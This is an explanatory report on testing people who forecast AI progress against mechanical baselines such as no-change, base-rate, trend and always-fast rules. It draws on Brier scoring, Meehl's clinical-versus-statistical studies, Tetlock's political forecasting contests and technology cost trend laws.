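# Mechanical extrapolation baselines as null models for the skill of people who forecast AI

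## What it means to test forecasters against a mechanical rule

A mechanical forecasting rule turns past data into a forecast without case-by-case judgment. It might repeat the latest value or continue the line that best fits the last five years. Researchers enter such rules in forecasting contests alongside people because a good score is hard to interpret by itself. The events may have been easy to predict, or the forecaster may have had a general tendency that happened to suit the period. Either could explain a good score on forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), since people who expected fast progress have more than once outscored people who did not.

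In a hypothetical case, two groups of people forecast the same ten AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). For each benchmark, they give the probability that the best score will pass a certain threshold within a year. The bullish group expects fast progress on all ten and gives high probabilities, while the cautious group gives low ones. By the end of the year, the best systems have passed eight of the ten thresholds, and the bullish group has won easily. Then someone scores a rule that assigns 80% to every question, and it beats the cautious group by about the same margin. The bullish group may still have known a good deal about the ten benchmarks, but its win is not much evidence of that knowledge, since a rule that used no information about individual benchmarks did about as well.

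### Benchmarks and the people who forecast them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs, with a method of marking the answers. Developers run their systems on it and publish the score, usually the percentage of tasks done correctly. The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because a system gets no marks for a right answer when the official answer is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, probably between 5% and 10% of the questions are flawed, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The many models Epoch had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems.

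A benchmark stops being informative when scores get near its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, count a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score any model has reached. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

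*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. In its data, the best score on every major benchmark rose steadily from 2020 on, though different benchmarks passed 90% at different times. Some of this regularity comes from the measure itself, because a record cannot fall. Anyone forecasting benchmark records therefore already knows the direction and only has to judge the speed. A rule that always predicts fast progress is a strong baseline on such questions, at least until a benchmark nears its ceiling and the rule begins to fail.

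The contests often compare superforecasters with domain experts. Organisers select superforecasters for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited at least 2,200 volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the researchers ranked everyone after the first year and gave the label to the top 60, about 2% of the field. Organisers recruit domain experts for their professional knowledge of the subject. For AI this is a broad category, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

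Groups of forecasters have differed in how fast they expected AI to progress. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, while superforecasters assigned 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters also underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins in an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, and they continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved.

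The experts look better informed about AI on figures like these, but they may only have been more bullish. Which group is more bullish can also change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster on the monthly panel expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while the median expert expected this by 2030. This counts against explaining the earlier results by a permanent difference in temperament between the groups.

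### How to score a probability

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Take the probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the questions:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability for question i, oᵢ is the outcome and n is the number of questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The rule in the invented case scored 0.04 eight times and 0.64 twice, for a total of 1.60 and an average of 0.16.

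To score the people, suppose that the cautious group gave 40% to all ten benchmarks, while the bullish group gave 70% to five and 90% to the other five. One benchmark in each set of five fell short. The table adds another imaginary group, whose members had some idea which benchmarks would fall short.

| Entrant | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 40% on all ten | 0.32 |
| Bullish group | 70% on five, 90% on five | 0.17 |
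| Rule | 80% on all ten | 0.16 |
| Discerning group | 90% on the eight that passed, 40% on the two that did not | 0.04 |

The bullish group's distinctions between benchmarks slightly worsened its score because they were unrelated to the outcomes. Nobody could have known beforehand that the rule's 80% would equal the actual frequency of success, but the comparison does not depend on that match. A rule that gave every benchmark 70% or 90% would have scored 0.17, the same as the bullish group. The discerning group's forecasts also average 80%, so it is no more bullish than the rule. Its much better score comes entirely from telling the two disappointing benchmarks apart from the rest, perhaps because its members had noticed that flawed questions would limit how much further scores on those two could rise.

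Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through a similar case with rain. His score runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of his. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who gave the same probability every time could do no better than 30%, which scores 0.21, while a long-run climate figure of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22. Brier noted that this gives the forecaster credit for recognising an unusually wet period, even without any ability to distinguish between occasions within it. The ten forecasts in his example did distinguish between occasions and scored about 0.10. Knowing the general level therefore improved the score by only 0.01, while distinguishing between occasions improved it by about a further 0.11. With ten AI benchmarks in a period of rapid progress, knowing the general level can matter more than distinguishing between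 cases, as the gap between 0.32 and 0.16 in the table shows.

### Disposition, insight and the null model

A disposition here means a general lean, such as expecting fast progress, that a forecaster applies to every question. Insight is knowledge that lets a forecaster tell which questions will turn out differently from a simple rule's prediction. Most forecasters presumably have some of each, and a single average score mixes their effects.

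*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates the effects of bias, information and noise on forecasting accuracy, and introduces it with an example. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice in each round, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without further knowledge, the right answer is always 25%, which earns an average Brier score of 0.1875. Someone who sees the first toss will answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Those answers still average 25%, but the score improves to 0.125, entirely because of the added information. Someone who sees neither toss and has a biased belief that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36% in every round and score about 0.20.

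Information in this model is close to what this report calls insight. Bias is not quite the same as disposition, because bias is by definition an error, while a bullish disposition can be right. A bullish disposition will look like insight for as long as AI progress stays fast.

Testing whether a forecaster had anything beyond a disposition requires a comparison with forecasts made without knowledge of the cases. A null model is a mechanical rule that produces such forecasts, and a forecaster must beat it to be credited with skill. Meteorologists have long worked this way. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose members maintain a guide to checking weather forecasts, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference is generally an unskilled one, such as random chance, persistence (the weather stays as it is) or climatology (the long-run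 average). The group defines skill this way because forecasts can become more accurate simply when the weather becomes easier to forecast.

### The inference, and where it stops

Applied to two groups of people, A and B, the argument runs as follows.

1. Group A scores better than group B on a set of questions.
2. A rule with no knowledge of the individual cases scores as well as A on the same questions.
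3. So A's score alone cannot show that A knew more than the rule.

The second step matters most because it measures how large a lead over B a forecaster can build without knowing anything about the particular benchmarks. In the invented case, that lead is as large as the bullish group's.

A may still have insight that the score does not prove, and the oldest well-known case of experts losing to a rule shows why. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time, which requires no study of the weather, would have been correct on 98.2% of the same occasions, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*.

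Yet he could evidently recognise dangerous conditions. A tornado appeared on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast one, but on fewer than 2% of all occasions. Both his yes-or-no forecasts and the practice of counting correct answers hid this ability. If he had given a probability of 28% on those 100 occasions and just under 1% on the others (figures available only in hindsight), his Brier score would have been about 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 of a rule that always gave the overall tornado frequency.

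Random error can also hide insight. In another version of the coin example from Satopää and colleagues, the forecaster hears the results of two tosses and believes both count, though only one does. This forecaster answers 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. By the model's measure, these answers carry as much information as the answers of the person who saw the first toss. But they are wrong in a quarter of rounds, so they score 0.25, which is worse than the score for always answering 25%.

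After a tie or a defeat it therefore makes sense to look at the individual forecasts, and to ask whether they ran higher for the events that happened than for those that did not. The bullish group averaged 80% on the benchmarks that passed and 80% on the two that fell short. That tells more strongly against insight than the tie does, though two failures are very few to judge by. (Whether a correct general lean deserves credit as knowledge in its own right is a separate dispute.)

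### The rules to build

Four families of rule matter for AI forecasts. A no-change rule forecasts that the latest known value or the status quo will continue. A base-rate rule gives each outcome a probability equal to its frequency in a set of comparable past cases. A trend rule fits a line or curve to past values and extends it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this with the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Forecasting AI Progress* to show how powerful such a simple method can be. An always-fast rule leans towards faster progress by a fixed amount on every question, and the constant 80% forecast in the invented case is a crude example.

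People do not reliably beat such rules. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert in Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting did slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a no-change rule and a trend rule.

Testing forecasters against mechanical rules means building the rules first, then scoring the rules and the forecasters on the same questions, and only then interpreting the result. Whoever builds the rules should settle every detail before the outcomes are known, using only data that the forecasters could also have seen. This matters most for the always-fast rule. Someone who already knows that eight out of ten thresholds were reached can set the rule's probability to 80%, and so make the forecasters look no better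 than a constant that nobody would have chosen at the time.

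## Experts against simple rules before AI forecasting

Psychologists worked out the conditions for a fair comparison between people and mechanical rules long before anyone made one for forecasts about AI. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, set them out in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He considered predictions about individuals, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or how a student would do at college. A clinician could study the case and form a judgment, or a clerk could put the facts of the case into a formula fitted to earlier cases.

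Meehl asked that the expert and the formula use the same data, since otherwise one might win only because of better information. He also asked that the formula be tested on new cases. A formula fitted to past cases partly reflects chance patterns in them, so it looks more accurate on those cases than it will on others.

By 1954 researchers had run about 20 contests of this kind. The clinicians always had the data that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more, which departed from the first condition in their favour. The formula did as well or better every time, although many of the formulas were not the best that the data allowed. Later studies had similar results. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, in which Meehl counts 136 studies from many fields and puts the share that favoured the clinician at 5% or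 less. The remaining studies include ties, so the figure shows that clinicians seldom won but doesn't show that formulas nearly always did.

In one study, the inputs to the formula were psychiatrists' loose impressions of patients, the kind they form in their ordinary work. The formula replaced only their judgment about how to combine those impressions. An expert can therefore notice everything that matters and still predict less accurately than a formula.

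### Political experts and their mechanical rivals

Clinicians see many similar patients, so researchers can fit a formula to earlier cases. World politics has fewer similar cases, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting contest there for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 experts whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They made about 28,000 forecasts, mostly for one to five years ahead, both inside and outside their specialities.

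A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a government might lose its position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock treated the ratings as probabilities.

He set four classes of mechanical competitor against the experts:

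- **Equal chances.** Each answer gets one third. Tetlock's nickname for this rule was the dart-throwing chimpanzee.
- **Base rates.** Each answer gets its past frequency.
- **Extrapolation.** The country's recent trend continues. A cautious version leans moderately towards that answer, while an aggressive version stakes far more on it.
- **Formal statistical models.** These were mostly generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, equations that predict a quantity from its own earlier values and from earlier values of related quantities.

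In an invented example, a country's economy grew by 4% last year, in a region where growth lands in the middle band half the time. The equal-chances rule assigns a 33% probability to growth above 3.25%. A base-rate rule might assign 25%, cautious extrapolation 50% and aggressive extrapolation 100%. Aggressive extrapolation earns a perfect score if growth stays above 3.25% and the worst possible score if it doesn't.

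Tetlock scored everyone on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster who gives every event the same probability, equal to how often such events happen on average, can have excellent calibration but no discrimination.

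The formal models performed best, followed by simple extrapolation, which narrowly beat the average expert. The equal-chances rule, which Tetlock calls the chimp, was slightly behind the expert. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, finished far below everyone else. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment* quotes Tetlock's book as placing human forecasters "distressingly closer to the chimp than to the formal statistical models".

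Base rates are harder to place in this order. LeCompte reports that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall that the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also object to the popular summary of the book, that experts did no better than the chimpanzee, because the experts did beat it, though not by much.

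Experts did poorly partly because they overestimated the probability of change relative to the status quo. LeCompte recounts that forecasters in general did this, and that specialists did it more than well-informed people from other fields. An extrapolation rule has the opposite bias because it assumes that existing patterns will continue. When most things carried on as before, that bias alone would have made the rule more accurate than many people who understood each country far better than any rule could.

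The same problem affects the book's best-known finding. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Hedgehogs did much worse than a rule that gives every outcome an equal chance. Foxes beat that rule and sometimes beat extrapolation too, though not by much, and Gardner and Tetlock credit them with modest but real insight. But LeCompte traces the hedgehogs' poor record to their stronger tendency to predict change, whereas foxes more often predicted modest change or none. Some of the foxes' lead may therefore have come from a preference for the status quo that happened to suit the period.

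Collins notes that foxes did better on discrimination as well as calibration. Both results could still reflect a tendency to favor "no change", which was often one of the three answers. Someone who always rated it highly would score well on discrimination wherever it was the most common outcome. The cases where foxes beat extrapolation are better evidence of insight, because the extrapolation rule already had most of any advantage that comes from favoring "no change".

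According to Collins, averaging the forecasts within each group nearly erased the difference in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes. The average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs included extreme optimists and extreme pessimists, whose errors partly cancelled. Averaging would not cancel errors this way in a group whose members all lean in the same direction, as people who forecast AI may do.

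### Caplan's objection to the chance rule

The economist Bryan Caplan thought the book treated experts too harshly. As Collins summarises the objection, Tetlock made the equal-chances rule look better by asking hard questions and supplying a short list of sensible answers. Nobody could answer, for example, that the economy would grow by a million per cent next year. Choosing the growth bands required knowledge of how economies behave, and a rule that spread its probability evenly over those bands benefited from that knowledge. Experts would have done much better than chance if the questionnaire had included some "dumb" questions. Caplan also complained that commentators seldom mention how badly the undergraduates did.

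This is a good objection to the comparison with chance. Collins replies that simple extrapolation is the fairer standard, and experts did poorly against that too. His reply answers both parts of Caplan's complaint. An extrapolation rule would also get the easy questions right, because it would not predict growth of a million per cent for an economy that grew by 2% last year. Adding such questions would widen the experts' lead over chance but barely change how they compare with extrapolation.

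Collins partly defends the experts. They were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, and many of their answers were probably off the top of their heads. A formal model of each question would have taken far more work. This defence is weaker for questions in their own specialities, where some of them presumably had models or well-rehearsed views to draw on, and where they still did no better than experts from other fields.

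### Where experts did beat base rates

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked some of his participants a few much longer-range questions, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, for reasons people partly understand, so that experts had a reasonable chance of doing well. One set of questions asked for the probability that a country would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another asked the same about changes to national borders, including secessions.

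The samples were small. Of the 13 participants in 1988, 4 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation and 9 as experts on borders. Participants spent only roughly a minute per country on the nuclear questions.

The researchers compared them with a no-change rule, which here gave every event a probability of zero, and with a base-rate rule, which used the frequency of such events over the forecast period itself. If a share *p* of the events happens, the no-change rule has a Brier score of *p*, because it scores 1 on each event that happens and 0 on the rest. Always forecasting *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is better. No one in 1988 or 1997 could have known *p*, so the base-rate rule was harder to beat than any rule available at the time.

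| Questions | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

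Proliferation experts matched the rules at five years and beat them clearly at 10 and 25. To find out why, Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between the events a forecaster rated likely and those they rated unlikely. A forecaster who gives every event the same probability has a resolution of zero, so a uniform tendency towards high or low probabilities does not raise it. The proliferation experts' resolution was 0.046, twice the non-experts' 0.023, while the two groups' calibration errors were almost equal at 0.002 and 0.003.

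In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. Experts were also less prone to false alarms, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that they might exaggerate risks to promote their subject. When experts gave a probability above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

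Both groups beat the base-rate rule on borders, but specialists did no better than the others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up to the study, compares the groups at every threshold for raising an alarm. For a given rate of false alarms, proliferation experts caught more of the real cases over all three periods. Border experts had an advantage only at some thresholds.

The nuclear result is the clearest evidence here that experts knew something a base rate leaves out, but it rests on very few events. The 42 nuclear questions each had three horizons, giving 126 forecasts to score. Ten of these ended in a new declared nuclear power, five of them for Pakistan, three for North Korea and two for India. Anyone who had identified those three countries in advance would have scored very well. At least one expert did so in 1997, writing that India and Pakistan were close to declaring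 and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away.

A better rule might also have picked them out. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions could reproduce the experts' forecasts, such as whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions or economic help could make it give up. The base-rate rule used no information about individual countries, so it treated Sweden the same as Pakistan. That made it easier for the experts to beat than the formulas in Meehl's contests, which used facts about each case.

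The 1997 participants also forecast nuclear war, and the experts' general lean toward low probabilities is enough to explain their better scores. Proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while non-experts put it at 13%. No such war occurred, and the experts' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, better than the non-experts' 0.06. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. With only one event to forecast, the scores could not test whether experts were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

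### Energy costs and two trend laws

Borders and nuclear status mostly stay as they are, but records on AI benchmarks keep rising, so "no change" is too easy a baseline for forecasts of them. The closest precedent is probably forecasting the cost of a new technology, which often falls for decades. In both cases, the natural baseline is a continuation of the trend.

Analysts commonly use two. Moore's law, in this general form, has cost falling by a roughly constant percentage each year:

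c(t) = c₀e^(−mt)

Wright's law ties cost to experience instead. Cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced, X, doubles:

c = c₀(X/X₀)^(−b)

If X grows exponentially at rate *g*, the second formula becomes c₀e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. The two therefore usually give similar forecasts, as *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) explains. In tests on about 60 technologies, both forecast better than several alternatives.

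Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such rules with experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of possible costs as well as a central estimate. The researchers also worked out what four versions of the two laws would have forecast from various past years, then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. They could do this for six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cells (devices that split water to make hydrogen).

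The design nearly meets Meehl's conditions. The formulas had not been fitted to the 2019 costs, and the experts could use both the published cost data and knowledge that was not yet in any dataset. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead.

The trend laws' central estimates were closer than the experts' to the average 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from a climate research centre. Their ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. If the trend laws' ranges were wider, that could partly explain why they contained the actual cost more often, but not why the central estimates were closer. In the 2030 forecasts that Meng and colleagues made for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally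 narrower than the trend laws' ranges.

The experts and the trend extrapolations both overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. Wind figures from Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, show how large such errors can be. In a 2015 survey, wind experts gave a low-cost estimate that they thought had only a 10% chance of proving too high, but actual costs were even lower. Over about five years, the cost of onshore wind fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so a rule based on the long-term rate would also have overestimated costs.

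Someone who took the trend forecasts and shifted each one modestly towards faster progress might well have beaten everybody, without knowing anything about any particular technology. But six technologies from one sector over one decade are weak evidence for a general rule. Their costs can move together, so a single wave of policy could explain most of the misses. According to CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases, and they leave open whether costs will keep falling faster than forecasts.

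Geothermal power shows how consistently expecting fast progress could lead experts astray. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) gathered data on all 514 geothermal plants commissioned over seventy years, with costs for 206 of them. They estimate that costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3% to 41%. Developers had used up many of the best sites early, and what a crew learns about drilling in one place often doesn't apply elsewhere. Yet the International Energy Agency's 2024 geothermal report, which also relied on expert elicitation, projected that costs would fall by up to 80% by 2035. The projection rests partly on new drilling methods, for which older plants may be a poor guide, though Mueller and colleagues doubt that these methods will bring rapid worldwide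 cost falls either. The experts' forecast runs against the past trend, but it can't be checked until 2035.

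## Fixed rules: no change, base rates and always predicting fast progress

Forecasters who always expected fast progress would have done well on the cost of wind power and badly on the cost of geothermal power. To find out how much of AI forecasters' success could come from the same expectation, someone has to write it as a rule precise enough that two people applying it would get the same numbers. Rules that forecast no change or a past frequency need the same precision. Each rule is short but involves choices that can change the result.

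### The no-change rule

The no-change rule uses only the latest value available on the information date (the last day whose data a forecaster or a rule may use) and predicts the same value for the day the question resolves. If the best score on a benchmark is 62% on the information date, the forecast for next December is also 62%. For a yes-or-no question, the builder compares the value with the threshold, so "Will the record pass 70% by December?" gets a probability of 0%. A cautious builder might use 2% instead.

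Some question sets suit the no-change rule especially well. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates many of its questions for AI forecasting systems from templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value. The no-change answer to all of these is no.

The no-change rule is strong on rare events. If a share *p* of the events happens, the rule's Brier score is worse than that of the best constant probability by *p*². For events that happen 5% of the time, the difference is 0.0025, so even someone who knew the exact frequency would barely improve on the rule. In the invented case of ten benchmarks, eight of which passed their thresholds, the difference is 0.64, because the rule would have scored 0.80 and a constant 80% would have scored 0.16.

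On numerical questions, the no-change rule's error equals the amount of change. That error is small for quantities that change slowly, which is part of the reason the Forecasting Research Institute gives for the rule doing well in the 2022 tournament. But if a benchmark record rises by two points a month, the forecast will be 24 points too low after a year, and the rule's forecasts for every other rising benchmark will also be too low.

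The no-change rule may work better for AI policy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions on current affairs. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no, because such institutions move slowly. A question about whether a government will pass a promised AI law by the end of the quarter has the same form.

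"No change" can also mean more than one thing. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, included one rule that always forecasts zero deaths and another that repeats the last observed monthly count. The two forecasts differ only when that count is above zero. Suppose an AI developer has released a new model every three months for two years. "No change" could mean that its current model remains its newest or that the releases continue, and whoever builds the baseline has to choose one in advance.

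How well a no-change forecast does also depends on the score. An earlier VIEWS contest asked for the change in monthly deaths, and one of its scores added a penalty when the forecast and the outcome were in clearly opposite directions. A forecast of no change has no direction, so it never incurs the penalty, and on this score it beat every entry. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) shows that the score often rewards people for forecasting a smaller change than they expect. In the paper's comparison of four methods for 2017 to 2019, no change scored 0.374 on it and a combination of several models scored 0.385, where lower is better. On mean squared error, no change came last, with 0.800 against 0.559 for the combined models.

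A lucky test period can have a similar effect. In a 2024 contest to forecast 13 weeks of online sales, one of more than 250 entrants submitted no-change forecasts and finished 12th. The test period started in early January, so year-end shopping inflated the average of the previous 12 weeks but not the last observed value. Nicolas Vandeput, who ran the contest, writes in the journal Foresight (2025) that the no-change rule would probably have done worse against the average a few weeks later. He advises against using the rule as a benchmark because it is often too easy to beat. The rule could also score unusually well in an AI contest that fell between two major model releases.

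### The base-rate rule

A base-rate rule starts from a list of comparable past cases, known as a reference class. The procedure has four steps.

1. Define the event and the class of past cases, using only data from before the information date.
2. Count the cases (*n*) and the number in which the event happened (*k*).
3. Turn the count into a probability, with a correction for small numbers.
4. Give that probability to every question the class covers.

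The correction is necessary because small counts produce extreme frequencies. If all four past cases ended the same way, the raw frequency is 100%, and one exception would then earn the worst possible score. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

probability = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This estimate treats every frequency between 0% and 100% as equally plausible before the data are seen (a uniform Beta(1,1) prior). *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* applies it to a human expert's check of 100 questions. Three questions were unanswerable, which gives 4/102, or 3.9%, and the system had resolved four wrongly, which gives 5/102, or 4.9%. The correction hardly matters with 100 cases but matters a great deal with four.

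Suppose the question is whether a benchmark's best score, now 45%, will rise by at least 20 points in the next year. In this invented example, the person building the baseline has a history of 40 "benchmark-years", each recording how much one benchmark's best score rose in one year.

| Comparable cases | Gained 20 points | Raw frequency | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmark-years | 14 of 40 | 35% | 36% |
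| Started at 80% or below | 14 of 30 | 47% | 47% |
| Started between 30% and 60% | 8 of 12 | 67% | 64% |
| Started between 30% and 60%, last two years only | 4 of 4 | 100% | 83% |

The estimate ranges from 36% to 83% depending on the class, even though the formula is the same. The first row is easy to reject because it includes benchmarks that start above 80%, which have no room to gain 20 points. Choosing among the others is harder because each narrower class resembles the question more closely but contains fewer cases, and the last row may reflect only two good years. One compromise is to pull the narrow class's estimate towards that of a wider class, for example by adding four imaginary cases with the second row's frequency of 47%. This lowers the last row's estimate to 73%.

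Even the 12 cases in the third row may not all be independent, since one new model can raise the record on several benchmarks at once.

Evidence can partly guide the choice of class. Akhtar and colleagues tested which properties of a benchmark are associated with saturation. Age and test set size had the most consistent links, while answer format had no reliable link. Matching past benchmarks on age and size therefore has more support than matching them on format, though reaching a ceiling is a different event from gaining 20 points in a year. Where the evidence doesn't settle the choice, a builder can enter several versions of the rule. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* included one version that drew on the same country's past 12 months and another that drew on any country over the past 20 years.

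A well-built base-rate rule is hard to beat. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared four AI forecasting systems with a rule that used market prices where a prediction market existed and base rates for questions about data series. Only one of the four beat the rule overall by a statistically significant margin. On the questions about data series, where the rule used only base rates, its Brier score works out at about 0.17, against 0.14 for the system that beat it overall.

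A base-rate rule usually fails when conditions change but its reference class stays the same. If AI progress speeds up, frequencies from slower years will be too low for every question at once, and the rule will look cautious for reasons unrelated to any particular benchmark.

### Three ways to always predict fast progress

The lean of an always-fast rule can take three forms, each with one adjustable number, or parameter.

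| Version | Input | Forecast | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | Which answer to each question means faster progress | The same probability, say 80%, on that answer | Slow periods and very demanding thresholds |
| Fixed multiple | Current value and past rate of progress | Progress at, say, 1.5 times the past rate | Ceilings, and past rates that were a fluke |
| Fixed delay | An optimist's published dates | Each date plus, say, nine months | Events the optimist put in the wrong order |

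The fixed-probability version requires someone to mark which answer to each question means faster progress. That answer is "yes" for "Will the record pass 70%?" and "no" for "Will the record still be below 70%?" Some questions have to be left out because neither answer clearly means faster progress, such as whether a company will publish a safety report. Whoever marks the questions should not know the outcomes.

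Suppose a benchmark record is now 40%, up 12 points from a year ago. A fixed multiple of 1.5 gives a forecast gain of 18 points over the next year, to 58%. Extended to four years, the forecast reaches 112%, so the builder needs to cap it at the benchmark's ceiling. A multiple of 1 gives the simplest kind of trend rule, a multiple of 0 gives the no-change rule, and anything in between gives an always-slow rule.

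The fixed-delay rule takes dates from someone known for expecting AI milestones early and moves each one later by the same amount. If the optimist expects one milestone in March 2027 and another in December 2027, a nine-month delay moves them to December 2027 and September 2028. These dates may still be earlier than most people's. A constant delay can easily be too long for near milestones and too short for distant ones, because the optimist's dates for distant milestones can be off by more.

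Both the multiple and the delay produce a value or a date, so for yes-or-no questions the builder also has to choose a probability in advance. One option is to assign 80% if the forecast value passes the threshold by the deadline and 20% if it does not.

The three versions also differ in how much information they use. A fixed probability uses nothing about individual benchmarks except which outcome counts as fast progress. The fixed multiple also uses each benchmark's history. The fixed delay uses everything the optimist knew about which milestones would come first. This makes it the least pure test of a general lean toward fast progress, since a forecaster may lose to it because of the optimist's knowledge.

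### The rule that says 80% every time

The fixed-probability version is simple enough to work out in full. Let *b* be the share of questions that resolve on the faster side. The rule scores 0.04 on those and 0.64 on the rest, so its average is

0.04b + 0.64(1 − b) = 0.64 − 0.6b

The opposite rule, always-slow, puts 20% on the faster side every time and scores 0.04 + 0.6*b*. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

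| Share resolving fast (b) | Always fast, 80% | Always slow, 20% | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
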